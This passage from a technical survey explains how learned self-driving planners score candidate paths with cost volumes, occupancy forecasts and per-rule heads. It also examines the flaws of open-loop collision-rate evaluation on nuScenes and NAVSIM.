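Seo and colleagues deliberately left a hazard out of their training data, but recorded data for self-driving cars usually lacks hazards anyway. Even thousands of hours of careful human driving contain hardly any collisions, so a cost head trained on them would have almost no unsafe examples. One way around this is to generate paths the human driver did not take and check whether a car following them would have hit anything in the recording.

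Zeng, Luo and colleagues first presented a planner based on this idea in 2019 and describe it in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021). The planner's central part is a cost volume, a grid that assigns a cost to every position the car could occupy at several moments in the near future.

### From lidar points to a path

The Neural Motion Planner chooses a path in five steps:

1. It takes the last ten lidar sweeps, which cover one second, and marks which cells of a grid contain a lidar point. The cells are 0.2 metres wide, and the grid reaches 70.4 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side. Further layers hold a detailed road map with lanes, stop signs and traffic lights.
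2. A convolutional network processes this grid. One branch outputs boxes around other vehicles and predicts their movement. The other outputs the cost volume, with one number per cell for each of seven moments from now to three seconds ahead, or about two million numbers in total.
3. A sampler draws paths that the car could physically drive. Half are straight lines, a quarter are circular arcs and a quarter are spirals that bend more and more sharply. Each path has a constant acceleration between −5 and +5 metres per second squared.
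4. For each path, the planner looks up the cost of the car's position at every moment and adds up the costs.
5. The car follows the path with the lowest total.

The planner reads only the cell under the car's centre, so the network has to learn to raise the cost around an obstacle by about half a car's width. The network also calculates the cost volume only once, before the planner samples any paths, so its traffic forecast is the same whether the car brakes or accelerates. A world model instead predicts a different future for each action.

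### Making the human path the cheapest

Nobody can label two million cells with correct costs. Zeng and colleagues instead compare the human driver's path with randomly sampled alternatives, using a max-margin loss:

loss = largest value over all alternatives of Σₜ max(0, ĉₜ − cₜ + dₜ + γₜ)

Here ĉₜ is the cost of the human's position at moment t, cₜ is the cost of the alternative's position, and dₜ is the distance between the two positions in metres. The term γₜ is a fixed penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule, for example by hitting a vehicle or entering a junction on red, and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the cost of every alternative exceeds that of the human path by at least dₜ + γₜ at every moment.

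Suppose a van has stopped ahead and the human brakes behind it. One alternative changes lanes, and the other drives on and hits the van after three seconds. Both are 0, 1 and 2 metres away from the human's position after one, two and three seconds. With made-up costs, a penalty of 10 and three moments instead of seven, the calculation is:

| Time | Human: cost | Lane change: cost | Lane change: loss | Driving on: cost | Driving on: loss |
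|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 s | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 s | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

The planner would already choose the human path, because its total of 7 is the lowest. The loss is still 9, because the position where the car hits the van should cost at least 12 more than the human's position but costs only 3 more. Training therefore raises the cost at the van and lowers it where the human stopped. This update ignores the lane change, because only the worst alternative contributes to the loss.

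### What a high cost means

A cost head's output estimates the chance of a violation, but the values in a cost volume have no such scale. Adding 50 to every cell at the three-second mark would change neither the loss nor the chosen path, so a budget of 2 or a threshold of 0.3 would be meaningless. Zeng and colleagues limit the costs to between −1,000 and +1,000 partly to stop them from shifting arbitrarily.

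A location can also have a high cost without a predicted collision. An empty car park 10 metres from the human path needs a margin of 10, the same as the penalty for hitting the van in the example. Running a red light and crashing carry the same penalty, so the volume cannot show which of the two the network predicts.

One advantage of learning from human choices is that a volume fitted to drivers' paths can pick up their caution without labels, such as giving cyclists room and slowing down near schools. Zeng and colleagues labelled no road users other than vehicles, so caution around pedestrians would have to come almost entirely from imitation.

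People can inspect the detected vehicles, their predicted movement and a picture of the cost volume, but the planner chooses its path from the volume alone. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, points out that the separate branches can produce inconsistent outputs. The network might detect a vehicle correctly and still assign a low cost to its position.

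### Costs computed from predicted occupancy

P3, a planner by Sadat and colleagues, derives its collision cost from a forecast of where other road users will be. Its network predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each 0.4-metre cell at each half-second up to five seconds ahead. It separates vehicles into types such as oncoming, crossing and parked, and also predicts road users hidden from the lidar. P3 keeps even unlikely objects for planning, whereas an ordinary detector discards those below a confidence threshold.

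The collision cost of a path at one moment, for one type of road user, is

w₁ × (highest occupancy under the car) + w₂ × (highest occupancy within a safety margin of the car) × speed

If occupancy under the car has a weight of 10 and occupancy within the margin has a weight of 1, occupancies of 0.2 and 0.5 give a cost of 7 at 10 metres per second and 4 at 4 metres per second. The planner therefore tends to slow down where occupancy is uncertain, as Kahn's collision-avoiding robots did. Other terms penalise crossing lane boundaries, running red lights, speeding, uncomfortable driving and leaving the route.

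Training fits the weights with a max-margin loss that has a separate safety term. If an alternative path collides at some moment, its collision cost at that moment must exceed that of the human's path by the required margin, and a smooth ride at other moments cannot compensate for the collision.

Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, removed the need for a detailed map. Their network predicts the road layout from lidar and receives only a rough instruction, such as to turn left in about 50 metres. It also predicts which cells are currently occupied and how each occupied cell will move, with up to three possible movements per cell. The probability that a cell is occupied later is one minus the probability that nothing moves into it. If occupancy could move in from two cells, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

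| Cost term in MP3 | How the planner computes it | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Highest occupancy under the car, for each class of road user | Where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians may be at each moment |
| Headway | Occupancy within 20 metres ahead, weighted by how much the gap falls short of a safe distance | Predicted speed of whatever is in front |
| Leaving the road | One minus the lowest drivable-road probability under the car | Map of the drivable area |
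| Lane keeping | Distance from the lane centre, difference in direction, and speed × uncertainty about the lane | Predicted lanes and their uncertainty |
| Route | Reward for distance travelled × lowest route probability on the way | Predicted route |
| Comfort | Jerk, sideways acceleration and curvature | The planned movement itself |

If the car brakes for an empty stretch of road, an engineer can find the cost term responsible, trace the predicted occupancy back to its cell, and check whether the lidar showed anything there. A cost head allows similar fault tracing, which is much harder with a single learned cost volume.

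The occupancy forecast is closer to a cost head than Zeng's volume is, because it is trained on the recorded positions of road users. P3 also trains the forecast with the planning loss, whereas Casas and colleagues freeze it before fitting the cost weights. Training for both planners concentrates on the hardest empty cells, so the forecast probabilities may be too high or too low, as with a cost head trained on rebalanced data.

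### Combining hand-written and learned costs

*ST-P3* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses cameras instead of lidar. Its network estimates the depth of each part of the camera images and places the image features on a 100-by-100-metre grid with half-metre cells. From this grid it predicts vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and the drivable area.

The cost of a path has two parts. The hand-written part resembles P3's collision cost, with additional terms for the distance to the vehicle ahead and to the lane lines. The learned part is a cost volume like Zeng's. A person can inspect the predicted road users and lanes, and a picture of the learned costs. In the scenes that Hu and colleagues show, places with cars mostly have high costs and open road has low costs. This is reassuring, but a few scenes are not enough to estimate how often the volume misses a car.

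A small recurrent network adjusts the lowest-cost path using features from the front camera, mainly to account for things like traffic lights. The planner does not score the adjusted path again, so the costs explain the initial choice but not necessarily what the car does.

This adjustment mattered in the CARLA driving simulator. When the car drifted away from the lane centre, the human-readable predicted map became much less accurate, probably because most training data came from normal driving. The lowest-cost path then generally went wrong, and the adjustment, which is not human-readable, brought the car back.

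Hu and colleagues report that on CARLA's long routes, ST-P3 completed 83% of the route on average, compared with 56% for Transfuser, the best of three other planners. But ST-P3's driving score, which reduces route completion for each infraction, was only 11, compared with 33 for Transfuser. ST-P3 drove further but lost much more of its score to infractions. On short routes, the two planners' driving scores were almost equal, at 55.1 for ST-P3 and 54.5 for Transfuser.

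### Collision rates on recorded data

Researchers mostly compare these planners by open-loop evaluation. The planner plans a path from sensor data recorded up to some moment, and the evaluator checks whether the path overlaps the positions that other road users later took. The car never drives the path. Collision rates measured this way are weak evidence about real driving, partly because a network given only the car's own motion can match leading planners on them, as *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found.

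The table gives the percentage of planned paths that collide within one, two and three seconds. A dash means the source gives no figure. The rates in the last two rows come from a comparison in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes.

| Test data | Planner | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 1,000 scenarios | Neural Motion Planner | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
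| | Direct imitation of the driver | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.72 |
| | Following the car ahead | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.39 |
| Sadat and colleagues, 1,500 scenarios | P3 | 0.05 | – | 0.17 |
| | Neural Motion Planner | 0.17 | – | 0.72 |
| | Direct imitation of the driver | 1.47 | – | 4.33 |
| Casas and colleagues, 1,000 scenarios | MP3 | – | – | 0.21 |
| | Neural Motion Planner | – | – | 0.83 |
| | Direct imitation of the driver | – | – | 2.17 |
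| nuScenes | ST-P3 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 1.27 |
| | Neural Motion Planner | – | – | 1.92 |

Collision rates can be compared reliably only within a dataset. The Neural Motion Planner collided in 0.72% to 0.83% of cases on the three private datasets and in 1.92% on nuScenes. P3 and MP3 each had about a quarter of the Neural Motion Planner's collision rate. However, largely the same group of researchers built all three planners and ran these comparisons, and Hu and colleagues note that the datasets and baselines are not public.

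The imitation planners in the first three datasets stayed closer to the human path than the Neural Motion Planner did at three seconds, but collided more than twice as often, so staying close to the human path on average is not enough to avoid collisions.

Casas and colleagues also tested the planners in 164 difficult simulated scenarios. MP3 completed 74% of them without a collision or other violation, compared with 23% for the Neural Motion Planner. This gap is better evidence than the open-loop figures because each car had to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions.

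### Removing the cost volume or the occupancy

Zeng and colleagues compared the learned volume with a hand-written one that assigned a cost of 0 to roads the car could take, 255 to detected vehicles and 100 elsewhere. With the same sampling method, collisions within three seconds rose from 0.78% with the learned volume to 2.21% with the hand-written one. This favours the learned volume, although the hand-written one was crude. It did not penalise straying from the middle of a lane or driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

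Removing the penalty γ from the loss had a smaller but clear effect, raising the collision rate to 1.40%. The volume therefore learned a good deal about collisions from the invented paths that crashed, beyond what it learned from imitation. Zeng and colleagues also report that a version without the vehicle-detection loss did worse, at 1.42%, but that version lacked γ as well. Compared with the 1.40% for removing γ alone, this shows that the detection loss made almost no difference to collisions when γ was absent.

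Sadat and colleagues ran the most informative ablation, because it changes the form of the collision cost in steps:

| Source of the collision cost | Collisions within 3 s | Collisions within 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trajectories of other road users | 0.40% | 2.94% |
| The same trajectories, drawn onto an occupancy grid | 0.22% | 2.36% |
| Occupancy predicted directly | 0.20% | 1.96% |
| Occupancy trained jointly with the planner | 0.17% | 1.78% |

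Most of the improvement at three seconds came from drawing the same predictions onto a grid, but only half of the improvement at five seconds did. Predicting occupancy directly probably matters more further ahead, when a vehicle could be in many places and a few trajectories can't cover them all. In a simulated test where previously hidden vehicles appeared and ignored traffic rules, P3 collided in 9.8% of runs, compared with 18.5% for a planner that used predicted trajectories.

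For MP3, Casas and colleagues removed the future-occupancy part of the loss and trained only the current occupancy and movement predictions. Distance driven per collision fell from 1,037 to 546 metres, and the share of scenarios completed without any violation fell from 74% to 69%, a difference of nine out of 164. They conclude that the full loss makes the planner about twice as safe, but distance per collision varies a lot. It ranged from 935 to 1,614 metres when only the route information changed, and giving the planner a correct map lowered it to 685.

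### Testing whether costly paths are unsafe

Abouelazm and colleagues measured whether the cost itself separates safe paths from unsafe ones, which these collision rates do not show. They trained one planner with several losses, including versions adapted from the Neural Motion Planner and ST-P3, and counted a path as unsafe if it collided or left the drivable area. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe path has a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

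They used nuScenes and 465 recordings from German roads, and did not train on the German recordings. Each cell gives the AUC, then the average open-loop collision rate of the chosen paths.

| What the loss rewards | nuScenes | German roads |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner style | 0.70 / 0.33% | 0.59 / 0.84% |
| ST-P3 style | 0.79 / 0.12% | 0.61 / 0.83% |
| Margin from distance to the human path only | 0.71 / 0.20% | 0.56 / 1.71% |
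| Margin from collisions and leaving the road only | 0.87 / 0.11% | 0.66 / 1.48% |
| Margin from all of these | 0.86 / 0.07% | 0.63 / 0.68% |

A cost trained only on distance to the human path still gave unsafe paths higher values than safe ones 71% of the time on nuScenes, so human choices carry information about danger. On the German roads, every version was much closer to guessing. Collision warnings based on these costs would miss many unsafe paths there or raise many false alarms. These results come from using the losses inside a newer planner, so the original networks might score differently.

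On the German roads, the loss with the best AUC had more than twice the collision rate of the combined loss. A likely reason is that the AUC covers all pairs of sampled paths, while the car's safety depends on the few paths with the lowest cost. Distance to the human path probably helps keep those few close to sensible driving.

### From grids to candidate paths

Newer planners in this line no longer calculate a cost for every cell. *QuAD* (2024) predicts occupancy only at the places and times that its candidate paths pass through. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that a full grid wastes training on places the car cannot reach. Their planner samples 512 drivable paths and gives each a cost between 0 and 100 at every moment in each of six possible traffic futures. For the first second, it uses the highest of the six costs. After that it uses their probability-weighted average, since the car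 can still change its plan.

Many other end-to-end planners output a path directly. Some, such as the system in *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), then adjust the path at run time to avoid areas predicted to be occupied. On nuScenes, the planner of Abouelazm and colleagues had an average collision rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3 and 0.08% and 0.06% for the small and large versions of SparseDrive, a direct planner. On this benchmark, planners with an explicit cost no longer collide more often than direct planners, but they do not clearly collide less often either.

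The difference was larger on the German roads, where SparseDrive's small version had a collision rate of 2.73% and the cost-based planner had 0.68%. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, had a rate of 0.87%. It stayed closer to the human path than the cost-based planner, but took almost two seconds per decision, while the cost-based planner took about a tenth of a second.

An explicit cost also allows engineers to change the planner's behaviour without retraining it. If an outside signal marks part of a path as unsafe, the planner of Abouelazm and colleagues moves the cost there towards the maximum:

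new cost = (1 − E) × old cost + E × 100

where E is between 0 and 1. In their example, a traffic light transmits that it is red, and the planner raises the cost of every path through the junction and finds one that stops. All of SparseDrive's candidate paths entered the junction, so rejecting the bad ones would have left none. Abouelazm and colleagues show this for a single scene and do not report how often it works.

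## Recorded driving data and the open-loop collision rate

Most collision rates published for nuScenes come from an overlap test. The dataset consists of 20-second recordings, mainly from Boston and Singapore, with the surrounding road users marked twice per second. From each starting moment, the planner outputs the car's position every half second for the next three seconds. The evaluation software places a box the size of the car at each position and checks whether it overlaps the recorded box of a vehicle or pedestrian. Of the 6,019 starting moments in the validation data, about 5,000 are followed by a full three seconds of recording. Papers report the percentage of collisions one, two and three seconds ahead, and usually the average of the three.

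The recorded road users never react to the plan. If the planner brakes harder than the human driver did, the car behind drives through the planned position, and the test counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The test can also miss danger because every plan starts from the human driver's real position, as Li, Yu and colleagues point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A planner that steers towards the kerb starts its next plan back in its lane, so its errors never add up.

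### UniAD and VAD

Later papers usually compare their planners with UniAD and VAD, which both forecast what other road users will do.

UniAD, the planner in *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving*, works from camera images. Its network tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts trajectories, predicts which cells of a grid will be occupied, and outputs a path. At run time, an optimiser then moves the path to minimise

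a × (distance from the original path) + b × Σ exp(−r²/2σ²)

where the sum runs over the predicted occupied cells near each planned position, r is the distance to the cell, and a, b and σ are constants. If σ were 1 metre, a cell 1 metre away would add 0.61 to the sum and a cell 3 metres away 0.01. The predicted occupancy therefore acts as a hand-written cost for being near other road users.

UniAD's published collision rates are 0.05%, 0.17% and 0.71% at one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.31%, which is less than half of ST-P3's. In an ablation of the planner, a collision penalty during training lowered the average from 0.88% to 0.73%, and the run-time adjustment lowered it further to 0.53%. The adjustment also moved the path further from the human driver's, from 0.44 to 0.54 metres at one second. (The ablated versions all scored worse than the final model, so their rates are only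 comparable with each other.)

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, put the forecast into training instead. Their network predicts lane lines, road boundaries and the trajectories of other road users, and the loss penalises a planned path in three ways:

- for coming within 1.5 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise of a predicted road user
- for coming within 1 metre of a predicted road boundary
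- for moving at an angle to the nearest lane

If the plan passes a predicted car at a distance of 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthwise, the penalty at that moment is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. At run time VAD outputs its path without checking it, just as LAMBDA acts on its trained policy alone.

VAD's average collision rate was 0.22%, compared with 0.28% without the three penalties. Each penalty alone also lowered the rate, to 0.24% for boundaries, 0.25% for lane direction and 0.26% for nearness to road users. With about 5,000 starting moments, the gap between 0.28% and 0.22% is roughly three collisions, which is too few to tell which penalty matters most.

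### A planner without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network without camera or lidar input. It received only 21 numbers, which encoded the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.31% for UniAD and 0.14% for VAD when VAD also received the car's own motion. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the gap between 0.19% and 0.14% amounts to about two or three of the 4,819 samples.

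Two of this network's inputs made the task easier. The command comes from the recording and is "left" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres left in the next three seconds. Other planners on nuScenes get the same command. The past positions may also leak information about the correct answer, so Li and colleagues removed them and trained a new version, Ego-MLP. They then scored it and the other planners with the same stricter test. They also measured how often a planned path crosses a road boundary, which they call the curb collision rate. The table gives averages over the three horizons.

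| Planner | Where it receives the car's own motion | Collisions | Boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Image encoder (published version) | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Image encoder and planner | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Image encoder (published version) | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | Image encoder and planner | 0.37% | 1.59% |
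| Ego-MLP | Its only input, apart from the command | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | – | 1.08% | 8.62% |

In their main results, Jiang and colleagues left the car's own motion out of VAD's planner "to avoid shortcut learning", but the image encoder still received it. Without that input, VAD collided about as often as a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

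Li and colleagues then fed blank images to the version of VAD that receives the car's motion in both places. Its object detection failed completely, but its collision rate only rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, which matches the published version's rate with working cameras. Simulated rain cut its mapping score from 47 to 13, but the collision rate fell slightly, to 0.29%. Changing the speed reading raised the collision rate much more, to 1.71% when the reading was half the true speed and 3.08% when it was one and a half times the true speed.

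### Why copying the driver avoids collisions

The car's recorded motion already reflects the human driver's actions to avoid a collision. Suppose a van has stopped 18 metres ahead, and the driver is travelling at 8 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. A network with no information about the van that continues this motion for three seconds plans a path of 24 − 9 = 15 metres and stays behind the van. If it continued the speed without the braking, it would plan 24 metres and hit the van. This fits the results of Zhai and colleagues, whose network had a collision rate of 0.49% with past positions only and 0.30% once it also received the acceleration.

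Predicting harm matters most before the driver has reacted, for example when a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Such moments are rare in nuScenes. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the data as driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough. This large share of straight driving can hide the value of perception. When they added a map-prediction task to their simple planner, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. The overall rate got worse because turns make up only 13% of the evaluation data.

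A low open-loop collision rate is poor evidence that a planner's occupancy forecast or cost volume identifies hazards, because the planner could score well by extending the car's current motion even if the forecast missed every hazard. Blanking the cameras is a useful control because it shows how much the score depends on perception.

The collision rate also leaves out any harm that the overlap test does not cover. Li and colleagues found that UniAD's run-time adjustment lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The adjustment's formula has a term for occupied cells but none for the edge of the road, so the optimiser can avoid a car by planning a path off the road. A planner can also score well on boundary crossings by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still. This gave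 it a boundary score of only 1.23% but a collision rate of 7.98%.

### One planner with several collision rates

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, found that papers had been comparing rates computed in different ways. The biggest difference is how they count over time. Suppose a planned path touches a parked car 2.5 seconds ahead and is clear at the other five moments. Here is how much it would add to each score under three rules:

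| Rule | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD: overlap at exactly that moment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAD: share of moments so far with an overlap | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Li and colleagues: any overlap so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

UniAD's test also leaves out pedestrians, and the two tests treat incomplete recordings differently. Weng and colleagues converted VAD's collision rate to UniAD's rules one step at a time. It rose from 0.21% to 0.51% without the averaging over time, then fell to 0.44% with UniAD's treatment of incomplete recordings and to 0.38% without pedestrians. UniAD's rate was 0.27% in their rerun under the same rules. VAD had looked safer than UniAD in the published figures, but its collision rate was higher under UniAD's rules.

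These tests register collisions even for the human driver's recorded path. The usual grid has cells half a metre wide, and the box representing the car doesn't rotate as the car turns. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of the recorded human paths overlap an obstacle on such a grid. Weng and colleagues put the human rate at 0.38% under UniAD's rules, higher than UniAD's own rate. Planner scores exclude these cases, which probably removes many of the tightest situations. The human rate fell to zero with cells a tenth of a metre wide and a box that turns with the car.

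### The case for keeping the test

Weng and colleagues argue that open-loop evaluation is "still very informative" once these errors are fixed. They scored four planners with a corrected test that includes pedestrians, then again on the 686 validation frames where the command was something other than to go straight. AD-MLP is their reimplementation of the network by Zhai and colleagues.

| Planner | Collisions, all frames | Collisions, turns and lane changes | Off the road, all frames |
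|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.20% | 0.94% | 1.21% |
| UniAD | 0.40% | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| VAD | 0.30% | 0.34% | 1.03% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.12% |

On all frames, the network without cameras had fewer collisions than UniAD and VAD, but on turns and lane changes it had about six times as many as UniAD. This is good evidence that the right subset can expose a planner that ignores its surroundings. However, the 686 frames in this subset contain only about 4,100 planned positions, so UniAD's 0.15% collision rate is around six overlaps. That makes it hard to say whether UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive differ there. PARA-Drive is also Weng and colleagues' own planner.

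Weng and colleagues also removed UniAD's run-time adjustment, and the model's collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They report that the adjustment often produces zigzag paths near several objects. Li and colleagues had found a small benefit from the same adjustment, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the evaluation.

Li and colleagues agree that recorded data has the advantage of real camera images and real traffic, which a simulator has to imitate. But they conclude that open-loop tests have problems that their boundary measure does not solve and that a better subset of frames would not fully solve. Whichever frames are chosen, the other drivers don't react and each plan starts from the human driver's position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors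 or the ability to recover from them.

### What papers report now

Researchers have more often reported other measures alongside the collision rate than replaced it. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) adopted the boundary measure of Li and colleagues. *UncAD* (2025) reports how often a path leaves the drivable area. Adding its method to VAD lowered that rate from 1.39% to 0.80% and the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17%. *PrismAD* (2026) adds a closed-loop collision test and a subset of nuScenes that contains only turns.

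*FocalAD* (2025) also uses Adv-nuSc, an adversarial version of nuScenes with more dangerous traffic. Its planner's collision rate rose from 0.09% on nuScenes to 0.97% on Adv-nuSc, the smallest relative increase among the planners compared. A low collision rate in ordinary traffic therefore gives little idea of how a planner copes when other road users behave aggressively.

Recent papers still use the original measure, and they still score it inconsistently. *SDPAD* (2026) reports it alongside NAVSIM, a newer benchmark. *ExploreVLA* (2026) describes two sets of scoring rules and gives an average of 0.10% under ST-P3's. *WAM-Diff* (2025) lists UniAD at 0.12% under ST-P3's rules and 0.31% under UniAD's own, so a rate quoted without its scoring rules can be misread by a factor of more than two.

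Which planner looks safer can still depend on the test. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compares UniAD's planner with a textbook method that searches a fixed set of paths. On the stricter test of Li and colleagues, the textbook planner collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%. On UniAD's coarser test, the rates were 0.75% for the textbook planner and 0.28% for UniAD's.

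Even if everyone calculated collision rates by the same rules, there would be too few collisions to test a planner's warnings on. At a rate of 0.3%, a validation set of 5,000 starting moments has about 15. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gets more examples by labelling near misses. It trains monitors, separate networks that estimate a planner's collision risk, and counts a plan as positive if it comes within 1 metre of a recorded road user. Before any collision correction, between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans from four planners, including UniAD and VAD, were positive. That gives several hundred positive examples per planner, enough to count missed warnings and false alarms separately. But a monitor trained on these labels learns to predict closeness, which is not always dangerous, since careful drivers on narrow streets often pass within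 a metre of parked cars.

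## Simulated and public-road driving with heads that score candidate paths

Recorded driving contains too few collisions to test a planner's collision warnings, but a simulator can calculate what would have happened on paths that nobody drove. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark based on this idea, and some planners now train directly on its scores. These planners compare many candidate paths, using a separate head for each rule. The collision head is in effect a cost head that scores a whole path instead of a single step.

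### How NAVSIM scores a path

The planner receives real camera images, lidar, the car's own motion and a command such as "left", and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves a model of the car along that path on a map, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new images during the four seconds, and nobody reacts to it. The score of a scene is

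score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered, as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
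- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever gets so close to another vehicle that, at its current speed and heading, it would hit it within a set time.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Suppose a car hits nothing, stays on the road, covers 80% of the reference distance, keeps a safe gap and rides smoothly. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. Following the vehicle ahead too closely would lower the score to 0.50. Clipping a traffic cone while keeping a safe gap would lower it to 0.46, and hitting a cyclist would lower it to 0 regardless of progress.

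For NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car that kept its speed and direction would score above 80 out of 100. In the remaining test scenes, a planner that received only the car's motion and the command scored 66, compared with 84 for TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, and 95 for the human driver. NAVSIM therefore rewards perception, which the collision rate on nuScenes largely did not.

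The benchmark also contains many more collisions. TransFuser's average NC was 97.7%, so it caused a collision in roughly 280 to 550 of the 12,000 test scenes, depending on how many were with static objects. But NAVSIM doesn't count some collisions against the car, such as those in which another vehicle hits it from behind. This removes many false collisions for planners that brake hard, but it also leaves most of what happens behind the car out of the score.

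### A second stage for recovering from errors

Because the planner plans only once per scene, the first version of NAVSIM cannot test whether it recovers from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage. They reconstructed each scene in three dimensions and rendered camera images from about a dozen positions that a car might have reached four seconds later, for example half a metre further left. The planner plans once from the real images and once from each rendered position. Positions close to the end of its first path count most:

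weight = exp(−distance² / 0.2)

Suppose the first path ends 0.2 metres from position A and 0.3 metres from position B, and all other positions are far away. A has a weight of 0.82 and B has a weight of 0.64. If the planner scores 0.9 starting from A and 0 starting from B, where it runs a red light, its second-stage score is the weighted average, 0.51. Multiplying this by a first-stage score of 0.92 gives 0.47.

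The score now also applies multiplicative penalties for driving the wrong way and running a red light, as it does for collisions, and its weighted average includes lane keeping. Other vehicles now react to the car according to a simple rule, but pedestrians still do not. The score ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, which removes labelling errors but, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, can hide real failures.

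Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in scores from a fully interactive simulator, compared with 70% for the single-stage score. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the two-stage score is linked to the performance of real vehicles.

### Hydra-MDP and its one head per rule

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, won the first NAVSIM challenge with a planner that chooses from a fixed set of paths:

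1. They drew 700,000 four-second paths from recorded driving and grouped them into 8,192 clusters. The cluster centres are the candidate paths.
2. They ran the simulator on every candidate in every training scene. With about 103,000 scenes, this gives some 840 million verdicts per rule.
3. A network combines each candidate with features from the cameras and lidar. One head per rule learns to predict the simulator's verdict, with the same kind of loss as SafeDreamer's cost head. Another head predicts how close the candidate is to the human driver's path.
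4. At run time, the planner combines the heads' outputs and follows the candidate with the lowest cost.

Step 2 largely solves the shortage of unsafe examples, because many of the labelled candidates would have crashed.

The combined cost is

cost = −(w₁ ln H + w₂ ln N + w₃ ln D + w₄ ln(5T + 2S + 5P))

where H is the closeness to the human path, N the predicted no-collision score, D staying on the road, T time to collision, S comfort and P progress. Li and colleagues chose the weights by a search. Good values of w₁ were between 0.01 and 0.1, of w₂ and w₃ between 0.1 and 1, and of w₄ between 1 and 10.

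Here are two made-up candidates behind a cyclist, with w₁ = 0.05, w₂ = w₃ = 0.5 and w₄ = 1:

| | Overtake now | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human path, H | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| No collision, N | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Stays on the road, D | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Time to collision, T | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Comfort, S | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Progress, P | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Cost without the collision term | −2.13 | −1.96 |
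| Cost with the collision term | −1.67 | −1.95 |

Without the collision head, the planner would overtake, because that path otherwise has the lower cost. The collision head adds 0.46 to the cost of overtaking and only 0.01 to the cost of waiting, so the planner waits.

However, the collision head cannot rule out a path on its own. If it had given overtaking a no-collision score of 0.71, the planner would have overtaken despite a predicted 29% chance of a crash. With w₂ at 0.1, the bottom of the range, it would overtake even at the original score of 0.40. NAVSIM's own score multiplies by the collision result at full strength, but the planner's formula weakens that factor whenever w₂ is below 1. Li and colleagues added the weights because the heads fit the simulator's results imperfectly.

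The table shows the NAVSIM results for several versions of the planner. All of them use the same 8,192 candidates.

| Version | No collision | Stays on the road | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation head only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Rule heads added | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
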